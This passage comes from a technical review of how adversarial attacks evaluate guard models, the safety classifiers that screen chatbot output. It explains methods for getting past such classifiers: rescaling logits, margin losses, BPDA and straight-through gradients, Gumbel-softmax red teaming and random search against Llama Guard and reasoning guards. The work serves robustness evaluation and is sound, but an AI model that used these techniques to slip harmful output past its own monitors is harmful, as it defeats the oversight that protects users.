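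They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales each training update to a standard length. A plausible explanation is that updates normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, whereas normalised updates keep pushing the logits apart. When the team replaced normalisation with gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long updates, average confidence fell to 97.16%. Adding normalisation to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised apparent accuracy under PWWS to 53.03%. Recalibration brought it back to 21.36%, so normalisation had created over 30 points of false robustness.

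A transfer attack might seem a simple way around the problem, since nothing blocks the search on the ordinary classifier. Raina and colleagues tried this against the DDi-AT model:

| Attack | Direct attack | Transfer from the ordinary classifier | Direct attack after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 39.18% | 48.91% | 31.80% |
| TextFooler | 56.54% | 52.47% | 18.36% |
| PWWS | 61.07% | 50.00% | 23.08% |
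| DeepWordBug | 66.73% | 48.53% | 22.89% |

Transferred examples lowered accuracy more than direct attacks did for three of the attack methods, but less for BAE, and accuracy stayed at about 50% in every case. The DDi-AT model had different weak points from the ordinary model, so examples tailored to one often failed against the other. An evaluator who relied on transfer alone would have reported more than twice the accuracy that remained under PWWS after recalibration.

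### How confident guard models are

Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of nine guard models with their accuracy on twelve benchmarks, mainly using expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A model that is right 70% of the time when it is 95% confident has an error of 25 points in that bin. When the guards classified responses, the average error ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard, to 28.0% for the worst.

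Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on a benchmark of user prompts with 90% to 100% confidence. Across further benchmarks, Liu and colleagues also describe Llama Guard 2 and two classifiers from HarmBench, a test suite for attacks on chatbots, as overconfident. The remaining three classifiers, MD-Judge and two versions of Aegis Guard, were not overconfident.

Guard models are plausibly exposed to masking by saturation, because they compute their verdicts with the same formula as the classifiers above, many are overconfident, and the ballot networks show that ordinary training can be enough to cause it. But the calibration study doesn't show that any guard's gradients are masked. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a logit gap of only 2.2, far below the 32-bit cut-off of 16.6. Raina and colleagues' ordinary film review classifier had an average confidence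 of 97%, yet recalibrating it only changed its accuracy under PWWS from 20.42% to 20.46%, so being somewhat overconfident is evidently not enough to cause masking. To find out how exposed a particular guard is, an evaluator would need the distribution of its raw logit gaps, since a bin labelled "90% to 100%" contains both harmless gaps of 3 and gaps of 30, which are well past the cut-off.

The cut-off also depends on the number format. A guard that computed its probabilities entirely in 16 bits would reach it at a confidence of about 99.95%, much closer to the range where these guards operate.

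In their experiments on text, Raina and colleagues tested only encoder models, which read a whole text and return a score for each class. Llama Guard and many other guards are decoder models, which are built to write text one token at a time and are far larger. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test large decoder models, so applying their results to today's guards remains an inference.

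### Rescaling the logits and replacing the loss

Evaluators can undo saturation by attacking a rescaled copy of the classifier. Suppose the classifier has a logit gap of 20 on some response. The true error signal is about 0.000000002, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the "unsafe" part of it to zero. Dividing both logits by 20 reduces the gap to 1 and raises the error signal to 0.27. It also makes the slopes of the logits 20 times smaller, but this reduction is trivial compared with the increase in the error signal.

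If the guard blocks at a threshold other than 0.5, rescaling the logits moves the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.2, and after division by 10 the same boundary is at a probability of 0.555. An evaluator who left the threshold at 0.9 would be testing a different classifier. Raina and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake by using the rescaled copy only for the search and scoring every result on the original.

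The right temperature is sometimes below 1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined GAIRAT, an image defence that had looked robust under plain PGD. Multiplying the logits by a constant before computing the loss strengthened the gradient, and the attack succeeded. An evaluator should therefore try several scales above and below 1, or choose the scale automatically. The MIFPE loss sets the scale automatically by dividing the logits at every step by the current gap between the two highest, so that the gap is always 1. Yu and colleagues derived a version that sets this gap from their error analysis, and report that it gave stronger attacks than the existing losses on three image datasets.

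Rescaling logits fixes only the gradient problems caused by their scale. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) multiplied the logits of several image defences by factors from 0.1 to 100. The measured accuracy of GAIRAT and a similar method tended to fall as the factor rose. The paper's own method didn't always follow this pattern, and AutoAttack still found more errors in it than the rescaled attack did. A classifier that passes the temperature test may therefore still be less robust than it appears.

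The other remedy removes the probability from the attack altogether. A margin loss works directly on the logits. For an unsafe response it is

M = z_safe − z_unsafe

and its gradient is ∇ₓ z_safe − ∇ₓ z_unsafe. This is the same direction as before, but without the factor 1 − p(unsafe) that made the cross-entropy gradient vanish. M is also easy to interpret, since it becomes positive exactly when the verdict flips at a threshold of 0.5. With more classes, the attacker subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest of the others.

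This version, known as the Carlini–Wagner loss, still depends on scale. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies its gradient by 1,000, which doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. But Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask even this gradient. They proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, so any common factor cancels. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that its attack, which works differently, also gives the same result when all logits are multiplied by any positive number.

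Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 image classifiers trained to be robust. With their improved version of PGD, average adversarial accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses removed about five points of apparent robustness on average. On individual models, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points higher than under DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

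DLR can't be applied directly to a guard with two verdicts because it needs a third logit. Replacing the third with the second wouldn't help, since the margin would then be divided by itself and the loss would be constant. Mahmood and colleagues had this problem with their ballot classifiers and modified DLR into something close to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which overcame the zero gradients. For most guard models, the plain difference between the two verdict logits is probably the natural choice. This requires access to the logits, because an evaluator can't recover the difference from a probability that has already rounded to 1.

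### Real gains from a high training temperature

Temperature can also improve a classifier if developers apply it during training. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 inside the training loss. A logit gap of 5 would normally give the correct class a probability of 0.993, but after division by 200 it gives only 0.506. To lower the loss, the model has to learn parameters that push the logits much further apart. Raina and colleagues suggest that this puts more distance between a typical text and the decision boundary, so an attack has to change the logits more to flip the verdict.

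Large gaps also saturate the probabilities, so the team had to separate any real gain from masking. They compared two film review classifiers, both trained with gradient normalisation and recalibrated before the attack. The high training temperature raised adversarial accuracy from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. Without recalibration, the high-temperature model would have scored 61.01% under PWWS, so about 30 points of that score came from masking and about 10 were a real gain over the recalibrated baseline. The gain is real in the sense that it survived these four attacks after recalibration, but a stronger attack might still reduce it.

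The method also improved models that had already undergone adversarial training. It raised one such model's accuracy under PWWS from 25.20% to 31.46%. For a model trained on DeepWordBug's adversarial examples, it improved accuracy against the other three attacks but slightly reduced accuracy against DeepWordBug.

The gains depended heavily on the data. At a temperature of 20, the emotion classifier's accuracy under PWWS rose only slightly, from 11.80% to 12.68%, and the news classifier's fell from 43.00% to 37.58%. When the team trained the news classifier on only 10,000 of the articles, the same temperature instead raised its accuracy from 42.08% to 49.21%. The team left the reason for this reversal to future work.

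## Non-differentiable steps between the prompt and the verdict

A saturated classifier still has a derivative, even if rounding reduces it to zero. Output screening also includes steps that have no useful derivative, and a gradient has to pass back through all of them to get from the verdict to the attacker's prompt.

### Where the derivative stops

Gradient methods can work on functions that aren't smooth. Many networks use rectifiers, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and the kink at zero causes little trouble. Output screening is a problem for these methods because it includes functions that are flat with occasional jumps and functions whose inputs aren't numbers.

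| Step | Derivative | What an evaluator can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the response | Zero for a given random draw, undefined where the chosen token switches | The average over many draws, which has a gradient |
| Text clean-up and re-tokenisation | Undefined | Comparisons between whole texts |
| Reasoning written before the verdict | Zero along the path through the sampled words | The gradient with the reasoning held fixed |
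| Block-or-pass answer | Zero through the threshold, but merely unavailable for the score behind it | The score, for anyone with access to it |

The chatbot writes each token by computing a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and using a random number to pick one. A tiny change in the probabilities nearly always leaves the pick unchanged, so the response stays the same and the derivative is zero. But the chance of an unsafe verdict, averaged over all possible random numbers, changes smoothly with the probabilities.

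The chatbot and the guard may split text into tokens differently. If they do, software has to turn the chatbot's tokens into text, perhaps strip formatting or odd characters, and split the result again for the guard. This process maps one string to another, and it has no derivative because a string can't change by an arbitrarily small amount.

Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, which adds a second sampling step inside the classifier. If x is the text under review and r the reasoning, the probability of an unsafe verdict is

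p(unsafe | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(unsafe | x, r)

An attacker can lower the probability of an unsafe verdict, p(unsafe), by changing the verdict that follows from a given reasoning text or by changing which reasoning the guard writes. Ordinary backpropagation from the verdict captures only the first effect. Suppose a guard writes either a text that raises concerns, after which p(unsafe) is 0.99, or one that raises none, after which it is 0.01. If the guard writes the first text with probability 0.9, the overall p(unsafe) is 0.892. Changing the input x so that the two texts were equally likely would cut this to 0.5, but the gradient computed with the reasoning held fixed would not include that effect.

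The last non-differentiable step is the threshold that turns the guard's score into a verdict. The company that runs the guard can read the score and differentiate that instead. An outsider who sees only "blocked" can't, although the score has a gradient.

### The straight-through estimator

Hard thresholds caused problems in training long before anyone attacked guard models. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes units that output only 0 or 1. The derivative of such a unit is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so no training signal passes through it.

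One of their remedies, which they credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, is the straight-through estimator. The network first runs normally, with the unit turning its input a into an output h of 0 or 1, and computes the loss L from the real output. Backpropagation then gives ∂L/∂h, the rate at which the loss changes with that output. The exact next step would multiply this by the unit's own derivative, zero. The estimator multiplies it by 1 instead:

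∂L/∂a ≈ ∂L/∂h

In other words, the backward pass treats the threshold as if it had copied its input. (*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers also use the name for a second, more principled estimator.)

The resulting gradient estimate is biased. Bengio and colleagues say it has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that this isn't guaranteed through several layers. It still gave the lowest test error, 1.39%, of the seven methods they compared on handwritten digits. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), however, networks that used the crude version in a hidden layer stayed below about 93% accuracy, while networks with a different estimator in that layer exceeded 98%.

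### Backward-pass approximation

BPDA applies the same idea to attacks. Many image defences put a clean-up step g in front of a classifier f, so the defended classifier computes f(g(x)). If g has no useful derivative, the attacker picks a smooth stand-in s that behaves similarly. He runs the real g and f forwards, then computes

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ J_s(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x))

where J_s is the stand-in's Jacobian and the last term is the gradient of f at the cleaned input. A denoiser returns an image close to the one it receives, so the natural stand-in is the identity function, s(x) = x. Its Jacobian drops out of the formula, and BPDA becomes the straight-through estimator.

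The staircase classifier that defeated PGD earlier, which rounds x up to the next tenth and blocks scores above 0.5, shows the effect. The slope of its loss with respect to the score is −1/score. At x = 0.53, the score is 0.6 and this slope is −1.67. Multiplying by the staircase's true slope gives 0, whereas multiplying by the identity's slope gives −1.67. With a step size of 0.02, the attack now moves:

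| Step | x | Real score | Loss | True gradient | BPDA gradient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 | −1.67 | blocked |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 | −1.67 | blocked |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | −2.00 | passed |

The first step doesn't change the loss, so an attacker who stopped there would miss the error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is only approximately right.

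If the stand-in is also used on the forward pass, the attack targets a different classifier. Suppose the staircase classifier blocks scores above 0.45 and the attack starts at x = 0.47. On a fully smoothed copy, whose score is x, the attack takes one step to 0.45, gets through and stops. The real classifier rounds 0.45 up to 0.5 and blocks it. With the real score on the forward pass, the attack keeps going and succeeds at 0.39. In a deep network, the later layers would also receive smoothed values that never occur in use, so their gradients would be computed at the wrong point. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack was useless against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

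### Results on the 2018 image defences

BPDA broke or weakened several of the defences in the ICLR 2018 case study. The "before" column comes from the original evaluations and the "after" column from attacks that used BPDA.

| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest versions) | over 60% | 0% |
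| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | about 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues used different stand-ins in different attacks. They used the identity function for JPEG compression and for reducing the number of colour levels. For two other input transformations, they combined BPDA with EOT because the transformations were random as well as non-differentiable. Thermometer encoding needed a different stand-in because its output does not resemble its input. With ten levels, for example, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They replaced each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that rises with the pixel value.

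Defense-GAN, which rebuilds each image with a generative model, resisted attack best. Athalye and colleagues could construct adversarial images that the generator could produce exactly, and a perfect rebuild would have left these unchanged. The actual rebuild is imperfect and altered them, which spoiled the attack. BPDA then succeeded only 45% of the time. The experiment cannot show whether this reflects some real robustness or a poor stand-in for the rebuilding step.

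A stand-in fails outright when it slopes in the opposite direction to the step it replaces. If the staircase classifier replaced x with 1 − x before rounding, its score would fall as x rose. An attacker using the identity as the stand-in would still lower x, which makes the response look more unsafe. The stand-in 1 − x would fix this, but the attacker has to know to use it.

Even a small mismatch between the official image preprocessing and the differentiable version used in an attack can weaken the attack. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked verifiers, models that score whether another model's answer about an image is right. The two versions matched exactly for most verifiers, but not for one called Molmo. In one test, Molmo's score for separating right answers from wrong ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell only from 0.754 to 0.744 under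 the white-box attack. The paper attributes this apparent resilience to the mismatch and leaves Molmo out of its white-box average.

Attackers can sometimes bypass the difficult step. Local intrinsic dimensionality, another of the 2018 methods, flags images based on their distance to their nearest neighbours. Its developers' gradient attacks on it failed because the gradient is based on an image's current neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues instead computed high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone, and found that the detector passed 97% of them as normal.

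### From an image denoiser to a sampled response

BPDA's identity stand-in works for a denoiser because the denoiser's output resembles its input. A chatbot also sits in front of a classifier, but its response doesn't resemble the prompt. In the tiger example, the identity would treat a change to the third word of the question as the same change to the third word of the answer, though the two words don't correspond. BPDA's success on image defences is therefore weak evidence that it would work from the prompt.

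A better substitute has to approximate the sampling itself. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), a survey, describes two ways to get around the sampling step. One is a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax, and the other is reinforcement learning, which needs only the classifier's score.

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logits and returns a weight for every token in the vocabulary instead of picking one token. Most of the weight usually falls on a single token. The chatbot feeds this weighted blend into its next step, and the classifier reads a response made of such blends. Every operation now has a derivative, so the gradient can run from the safety score through the response to the prompt. At the end, the method keeps only the highest-weighted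 token at each position of the prompt and tests the resulting prompt on the real chatbot.

The team generated 200 prompts with each method and asked a larger, independent classifier how many were distinct and drew an unsafe response:

| Method | Judge reads prompt and response | Judge reads response only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, plain | 33% | 12% |
| Gradient, with a penalty for unnatural prompts | 86% | 62% |
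| Reinforcement learning | 11% | 12% |

A gradient can get past the non-differentiable steps, at least in a small system. Whether this works better than reinforcement learning is less certain. The plain version of the gradient method had no advantage when the classifier scored only the response, and Wichers and colleagues tried 500 to 1,000 settings for each of their own methods but only about 40 for the reinforcement learning baseline.

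The set-up was also far from a modern deployment. The chatbot and classifier were both 2-billion-parameter LaMDA models, and training used prompts of six tokens and responses of four. Using the same kind of model for both probably also avoided the re-tokenisation problem, since a blend of two tokens has no spelling for a different tokeniser to split. With longer responses, the gradient would pass through many more approximate steps, and it is unclear how useful it would remain.

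Wichers and colleagues were looking for prompts that produce unsafe responses, and they used the classifier to recognise those responses. An attacker who wants to evade an output classifier needs a harmful response that the classifier labels safe. The classifier's score can't measure both harm and evasion, so the attack would need a separate way to judge harm. The plain method did sometimes exploit classifier errors, but these were false positives, in which the classifier flagged harmless responses.

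### Ways to test without the full gradient

Most evaluators can leave out the chatbot. They can alter unsafe responses directly, test the classifier alone, and count only the altered responses that are still unsafe. *TraceGuard* (2026) applied a similar criterion to verifiers that check a language model's written reasoning for manipulation. An attack with gradient access added text to each piece of reasoning, and it counted as successful only if the manipulation survived and the verifier labeled the reasoning benign. The attack succeeded against the undefended verifiers in 34.4% to 47.8% of cases, depending on the verifier and the effort allowed.

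Such a test removes the break in the gradient caused by sampling, but it does not show whether any prompt could make the chatbot write the altered text. It can also miss errors that arise in the clean-up step if evaluators feed text straight to the classifier.

When the evaluator has a score but no gradient, he can estimate the gradient from differences in the score. The simplest method, finite differences, nudges one coordinate at a time up and down by ε and divides the change in loss by 2ε. With N coordinates, this takes 2N queries. For a response of 500 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, one gradient would take about 4 million queries. Simultaneous perturbation, which Bengio and colleagues also discuss, nudges all coordinates at once in random directions. It needs only two queries per estimate, but each estimate is much noisier.

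Neither method defeats masking unless its nudges are wide enough to cross a step. At x = 0.53 on the original staircase, a nudge of 0.01 either way leaves the score at 0.6, so the estimated slope is zero. A nudge of 0.05 either way gives scores of 0.6 and 0.5, so the estimate is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.1 = 1, the slope of the underlying smooth classifier.

A different estimator suits sampling, because it works with the probabilities of the choices. Suppose the chatbot makes a single yes-or-no choice h, which is 1 with probability p = 0.6, and p depends on a logit a. The loss is 1 if h = 1 and 0 otherwise. The estimator, a case of a method called REINFORCE, is

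estimate of the gradient with respect to a = (h − p) · (L − b)

where b is any constant. With b = 0, a draw of h = 1 gives 0.4 and a draw of h = 0 gives 0. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is exactly the slope of the average loss, p(1 − p). With b = 0.4, both draws give 0.24 and the noise disappears. A real response involves hundreds of choices among tens of thousands of tokens, so no constant removes all the noise, and an attack may fail because its estimates are too rough. Reinforcement learning attacks rely on this family of estimators. They leave untested whatever the chatbot never happened to write.

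A block-or-pass verdict is harder for an attacker to work with than a score. For a fixed response, the difference between two verdicts is zero unless one probe is blocked and the other passes. If an unsafe response is blocked and a permitted variation of it passes, that variation is already an adversarial example, so the attacker sees no sign of progress before his first success. If the chatbot samples a new response each time, he can recover a rough score by repeating the prompt. For example, if the system blocks 83 of 100 responses, the block rate for that prompt is about 83%, give or take 4 points. Otherwise, he can train a substitute model on the verdicts, as Papernot and colleagues did for image classifiers.

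The last option is to search without gradients, by proposing changes and keeping those that help. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive random search against three guards that screen prompts. Llama Guard let through 47.1% of the resulting prompts, SelfDefend 29.2%, and the team's own SelfGrader none. Only 5.7% of the prompts both passed Llama Guard and got a harmful answer from the chatbot, because the chatbot refused most of what the guard let through. An evaluator who reported only the 5.7% would have missed how weak the guard was.

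SelfGrader's zero comes from one search on one set of prompts. SelfGrader computes its score from the logits of number tokens, so an evaluator with the weights could also attack it with gradients. Random search avoids bad gradients, but it can miss rare errors for the reasons given earlier, and token-swap searches for text have other problems.

### Guard models that reason before the verdict

Reasoning guards combine several of these non-differentiable steps. *GuardReasoner* (2025) introduced a guard trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning improves performance. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guards with and without reasoning on the same base model and data and found that it did, especially on harder adversarial benchmarks. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, made a similar comparison on a smaller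 base model and found no benefit, with average F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

When Na sampled the reasoning several times, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. A simple probe of the guard's internal state also gave nearly the same confidence early in the reasoning as at the verdict, about 0.67. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is mostly fixed before it writes its reasoning. If so, an evaluator could compute gradients through the guard's verdict without reasoning, then score every result on the full guard. This is an inference, and Na tested only unattacked inputs. The verdicts would also be stable if the reasoning mattered but every sample reached the same conclusion.

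The other measurement points to saturation. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful ones, compared with 44.8% for a small classifier without reasoning. Na attributes the gap to scores that bunch near 0 and 1. Once a guard has written that a response is dangerous, the verdict is nearly certain, so the gradient may be very small when the reasoning is held fixed.

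None of these comparisons isolates gradient masking. *Safety Through Reasoning* reports benchmark scores, and Na measured robustness to wrong labels in the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested GuardReasoner, but not with the random search. When GuardReasoner judged responses, common jailbreaks succeeded 4.78% of the time on average. Attacks that rewrote their prompts using feedback succeeded at least 25% of the time. The prompts differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it shows that a low success rate for ready-made attacks can be weak evidence of robustness. To detect masking, researchers would have to compare gradient attacks with gradient-free ones on the same guard and inputs.

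Slow classification could also hide errors. Zhang and colleagues found that GuardReasoner took 11.90 seconds to judge a prompt and Llama Guard took 0.71 seconds. Running 10,000 queries one after another would therefore take about 33 hours against GuardReasoner and 2 hours against Llama Guard. An evaluator who gives both attacks the same amount of time will search GuardReasoner far less thoroughly and may record the difference as robustness. Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that a defence is no more robust if it only makes each attack take ten times as long.

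## Discrete text and the failure of gradient-guided search

A gradient can be exact and unsaturated and still be a poor guide for an attack on text. An evaluator who has a guard's weights and edits the response directly, rather than through a chatbot, can usually compute such a gradient. It measures how the guard's verdict changes when a token's vector (its embedding) moves by a tiny amount. But the evaluator has to replace the whole token, which usually changes the vector by a large amount, and the gradient at the original vector may be of little use for predicting the verdict at the new one.

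### Estimating the effect of a token swap

Let G be the guard's logit gap, z_unsafe − z_safe. With a threshold of 0.5, the response gets through once G drops below 0. Suppose the attacker replaces token a with token b, and write e_a and e_b for their vectors. The first-order estimate of the effect is

ΔG ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇G

where ∇G is the gradient of G with respect to the vector at that position, computed with token a still in place. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

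This estimate is popular because it takes little compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token response has about 50 million possible single-token swaps, and testing them all would take about 50 million runs of the guard. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and some multiplication then gives an estimate for every swap.

The estimate is reliable only if G changes at a nearly constant rate between the two vectors. Take a toy guard in which a token's vector is a single number v, and

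G(v) = v³ − 2v + 1

The response currently has a token at v = 0, where G is 1 and the verdict is "unsafe". The slope there is −2. That slope is correct: moving v to 0.01 would lower G to 0.98. The vocabulary has three other tokens:

| Vector of the new token | Estimated change in G | True change in G | G after the swap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.875 | 0.125 | unsafe |
| 2 | −4 | +4 | 5 | unsafe |
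| −2 | +4 | −4 | −3 | safe |

The estimate is close for the nearby token, but for the two distant ones it has the right size and the wrong sign. The error here is v³, so a token four times as far away has an error 64 times as large. As a result, the top-ranked swap makes the response look much more unsafe to the classifier, and the only swap that gets the response past it ranks last.

Attacks can protect against this by using the estimates only to draw up a shortlist, then running the guard on each candidate. With a shortlist of two, the attack would find that the token at 2 is a mistake and settle for the one at 0.5. The slope there is −1.25, and the token at −2 still ranks last by estimate, so the attack never tries it and gets stuck. An attack that ignored the gradient and tried every token would need at most three tries.

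Changing several tokens at once introduces another source of error, because summing the first-order estimates assumes that the swaps don't interact, and in language they often do. One "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence and a second can reverse it back, but the sum counts each "not" as if the other weren't there.

### Attacks on token vectors and attacks on text

An attacker who could set v to any number would beat the toy guard easily. PGD would follow the slope from 0 to about 0.8, where G is −0.09 and the verdict is "safe". But no token has the vector 0.8, and the nearest one, at 0.5, changes the verdict back to "unsafe". The attack on vectors has found a real error in the guard's function and shown that the gradient is useful, but it hasn't found a text that fools the guard.

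A failed attack on vectors can be misleading too. The toy guard gives the verdict "unsafe" for every v from −0.6 to 0.6, so it is fully robust to vector changes of that size, but the token at −2 still evades it. A small region around a token's vector may contain no other token, and robustness inside such a region doesn't show that a guard is robust to word swaps.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked the token vectors of Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta. They used 2,000 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. The guard judged each statement as user text. PGD could change the statement's vectors but not the surrounding instructions. It succeeded on 1,609 texts (80.45%).

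For most of these texts, then, the guard had a gradient that an attack could use, so saturation can't have been blocking the attack. The guard was classifying prompts, but it seems fairly safe to infer that the result also applies to a chatbot's responses, because Llama Guard computes both verdicts from the same two logits.

The 80.45% success rate probably overstates the damage, though. On a separate sample of 500 unaltered ToxiGen texts, the guard was right only 69.2% of the time. At that rate, it would have been right on about 1,384 of the 2,000 texts before the attack, fewer than the 1,609 successes, so some of the successes must be texts it already got wrong. If all of the roughly 616 texts it already got wrong count as successes, the attack caused about 993 new errors, still 72% of the texts the guard had right. The 80.45% also combines hateful statements that passed as safe with harmless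 ones that the guard flagged, and only the first kind helps someone evade a filter.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't specify whether this attack ended with real tokens. Their attack on smaller classifiers did, because after moving the vectors it replaced each one with a nearby valid token. They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, each trained as a toxicity classifier on two datasets. The attack succeeded on 32.6% to 69.1% of texts, so gradients can guide real text edits, at least against small classifiers.

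The edited texts had much less effect on Llama Guard 2. Only 1.8% to 14.6% of them transferred, meaning that the guard classified the original correctly but not the edited version. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call this "near-zero" in one place and "partial but non-trivial" in another. The second description fits better. The lowest rates come from Jigsaw, a dataset of human-written comments, many of them merely rude. Llama Guard 2's policy doesn't cover rudeness, and the guard caught only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before editing, so few of those could transfer. For toxic ToxiGen statements alone, the transfer rates were 30.8% and 42.2%, depending on the source classifier.

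### Masking or a weak search

The text attack's failure against the toy guard is probably better called "weak search" than gradient masking. The guard's gradient is intact, and an attacker who can move vectors freely can use it successfully. The attack on text fails because it relies on the gradient for jumps that are too long. A broad definition of masking would include this case, because a token that fools the guard exists and the gradient doesn't help the attack find it. But any neural text classifier can have this problem, with or without a defence, so the term would no longer distinguish a guard with a broken gradient from an ordinary one.

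Whichever name we use, the toy guard looks more robust than it is, and Uesato and colleagues' obscurity (the true risk minus the measured risk) is the same. But the name matters when the evaluator decides what to fix. Rescaling the logits can restore a saturated gradient, but it doesn't help with the toy guard, because dividing G by 10 divides every estimate by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. A smooth stand-in for a non-differentiable step wouldn't help either, since the toy guard has no such step. A wider search does help, with longer shortlists or several starting points.

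The difference also matters when a developer claims that training has made a guard more robust. If a token-swap attack succeeds less often after the training, the training may have removed errors. It may instead have left the errors in place and made G curve more sharply between tokens, so that the swap estimates became worse. One-step adversarial training did something similar to the photo classifier described earlier, whose loss curved sharply around each image. In a guard, this would be masking in the full sense, because the training would have made the gradient less useful.

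An evaluator could check for this by sampling a few thousand random swaps and comparing the estimated effect of each with its true effect, on the guard before and after training. A much lower correlation after training would suggest that misleading estimates account for at least part of the apparent gain. A similar correlation would make that explanation less likely, but the search could still be too weak to find the errors in either version of the guard.

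### Text attacks on cases with known solutions

A more direct way to judge a search is to test it on problems that have a solution. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) did this for text in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, adapting an idea previously used on image classifiers.

They had first tried to make chatbots produce toxic text with two existing attacks. ARCA changes tokens one position at a time. GBDA optimises a probability for every token at every position, using the same kind of smooth approximation as the Gumbel-softmax method described earlier. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens. Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid harmful output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to expose its vulnerabilities.

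To separate the two explanations, the team built test cases from GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after some unusual contexts it continues with something else, such as a closing bracket. The team took many openings like "Barack" from Wikipedia, tried up to a million token sequences in front of each, and made the rarest next token the target. An attack passed the test if it found any sequence that produced the target. The team chose cases in which the target had a probability of about one in a million.

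| Tokens the attack could use | Cases solved by ARCA | Cases solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force solves every case because it supplied the solutions, so any lower score in the table means the attack missed solutions that exist. ARCA missed almost nine in ten solutions, and more than two thirds even with ten times as many tokens. Carlini and colleagues add that GPT-2 is easier to attack than a chatbot like Vicuna. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

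The same paper also attacked models that accept images as well as text. An image reaches the language model as a series of vectors that don't have to match any token, and its pixels can change by small amounts. PGD on the image made all four models produce the chosen toxic text every time. Two of them, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, use Vicuna as their language model, so the result shows that some vectors make a Vicuna-based system misbehave. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would find strings that do the same. The 8% and 100% success rates aren't directly comparable, because an image gives the attacker far more freedom than 30 tokens do, and the team set no tight limit on how much the image could change.

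A guard's verdict is also a next token, so the same kind of test should work on guards. The pass rates wouldn't carry over, since "safe" is one of two expected answers rather than a one-in-a-million continuation. An evaluator could take a 50-word response and allow 20 possible replacements for each word, which gives 1,000 single swaps and 490,000 double swaps. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.71 seconds per verdict for Llama Guard, so trying every double swap would take about four days on one machine. If some swaps flip the verdict while the response stays unsafe, the evaluator can use that response to test a faster attack. A good score would only show that the attack finds errors one or two swaps away, because brute force quickly becomes impractical beyond that.

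### Random search on guard models

Random search doesn't use the swap estimate, but it can still be weak. The results of Zhang and colleagues' random search on three prompt guards, described earlier, look different when compared with results for the same kind of prompts without the attack. The search started from 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and looked for extra text that would push each guard towards its "allow" answer.

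| Guard | Original prompts let through | Prompts let through after random search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56.2% | 47.1% |
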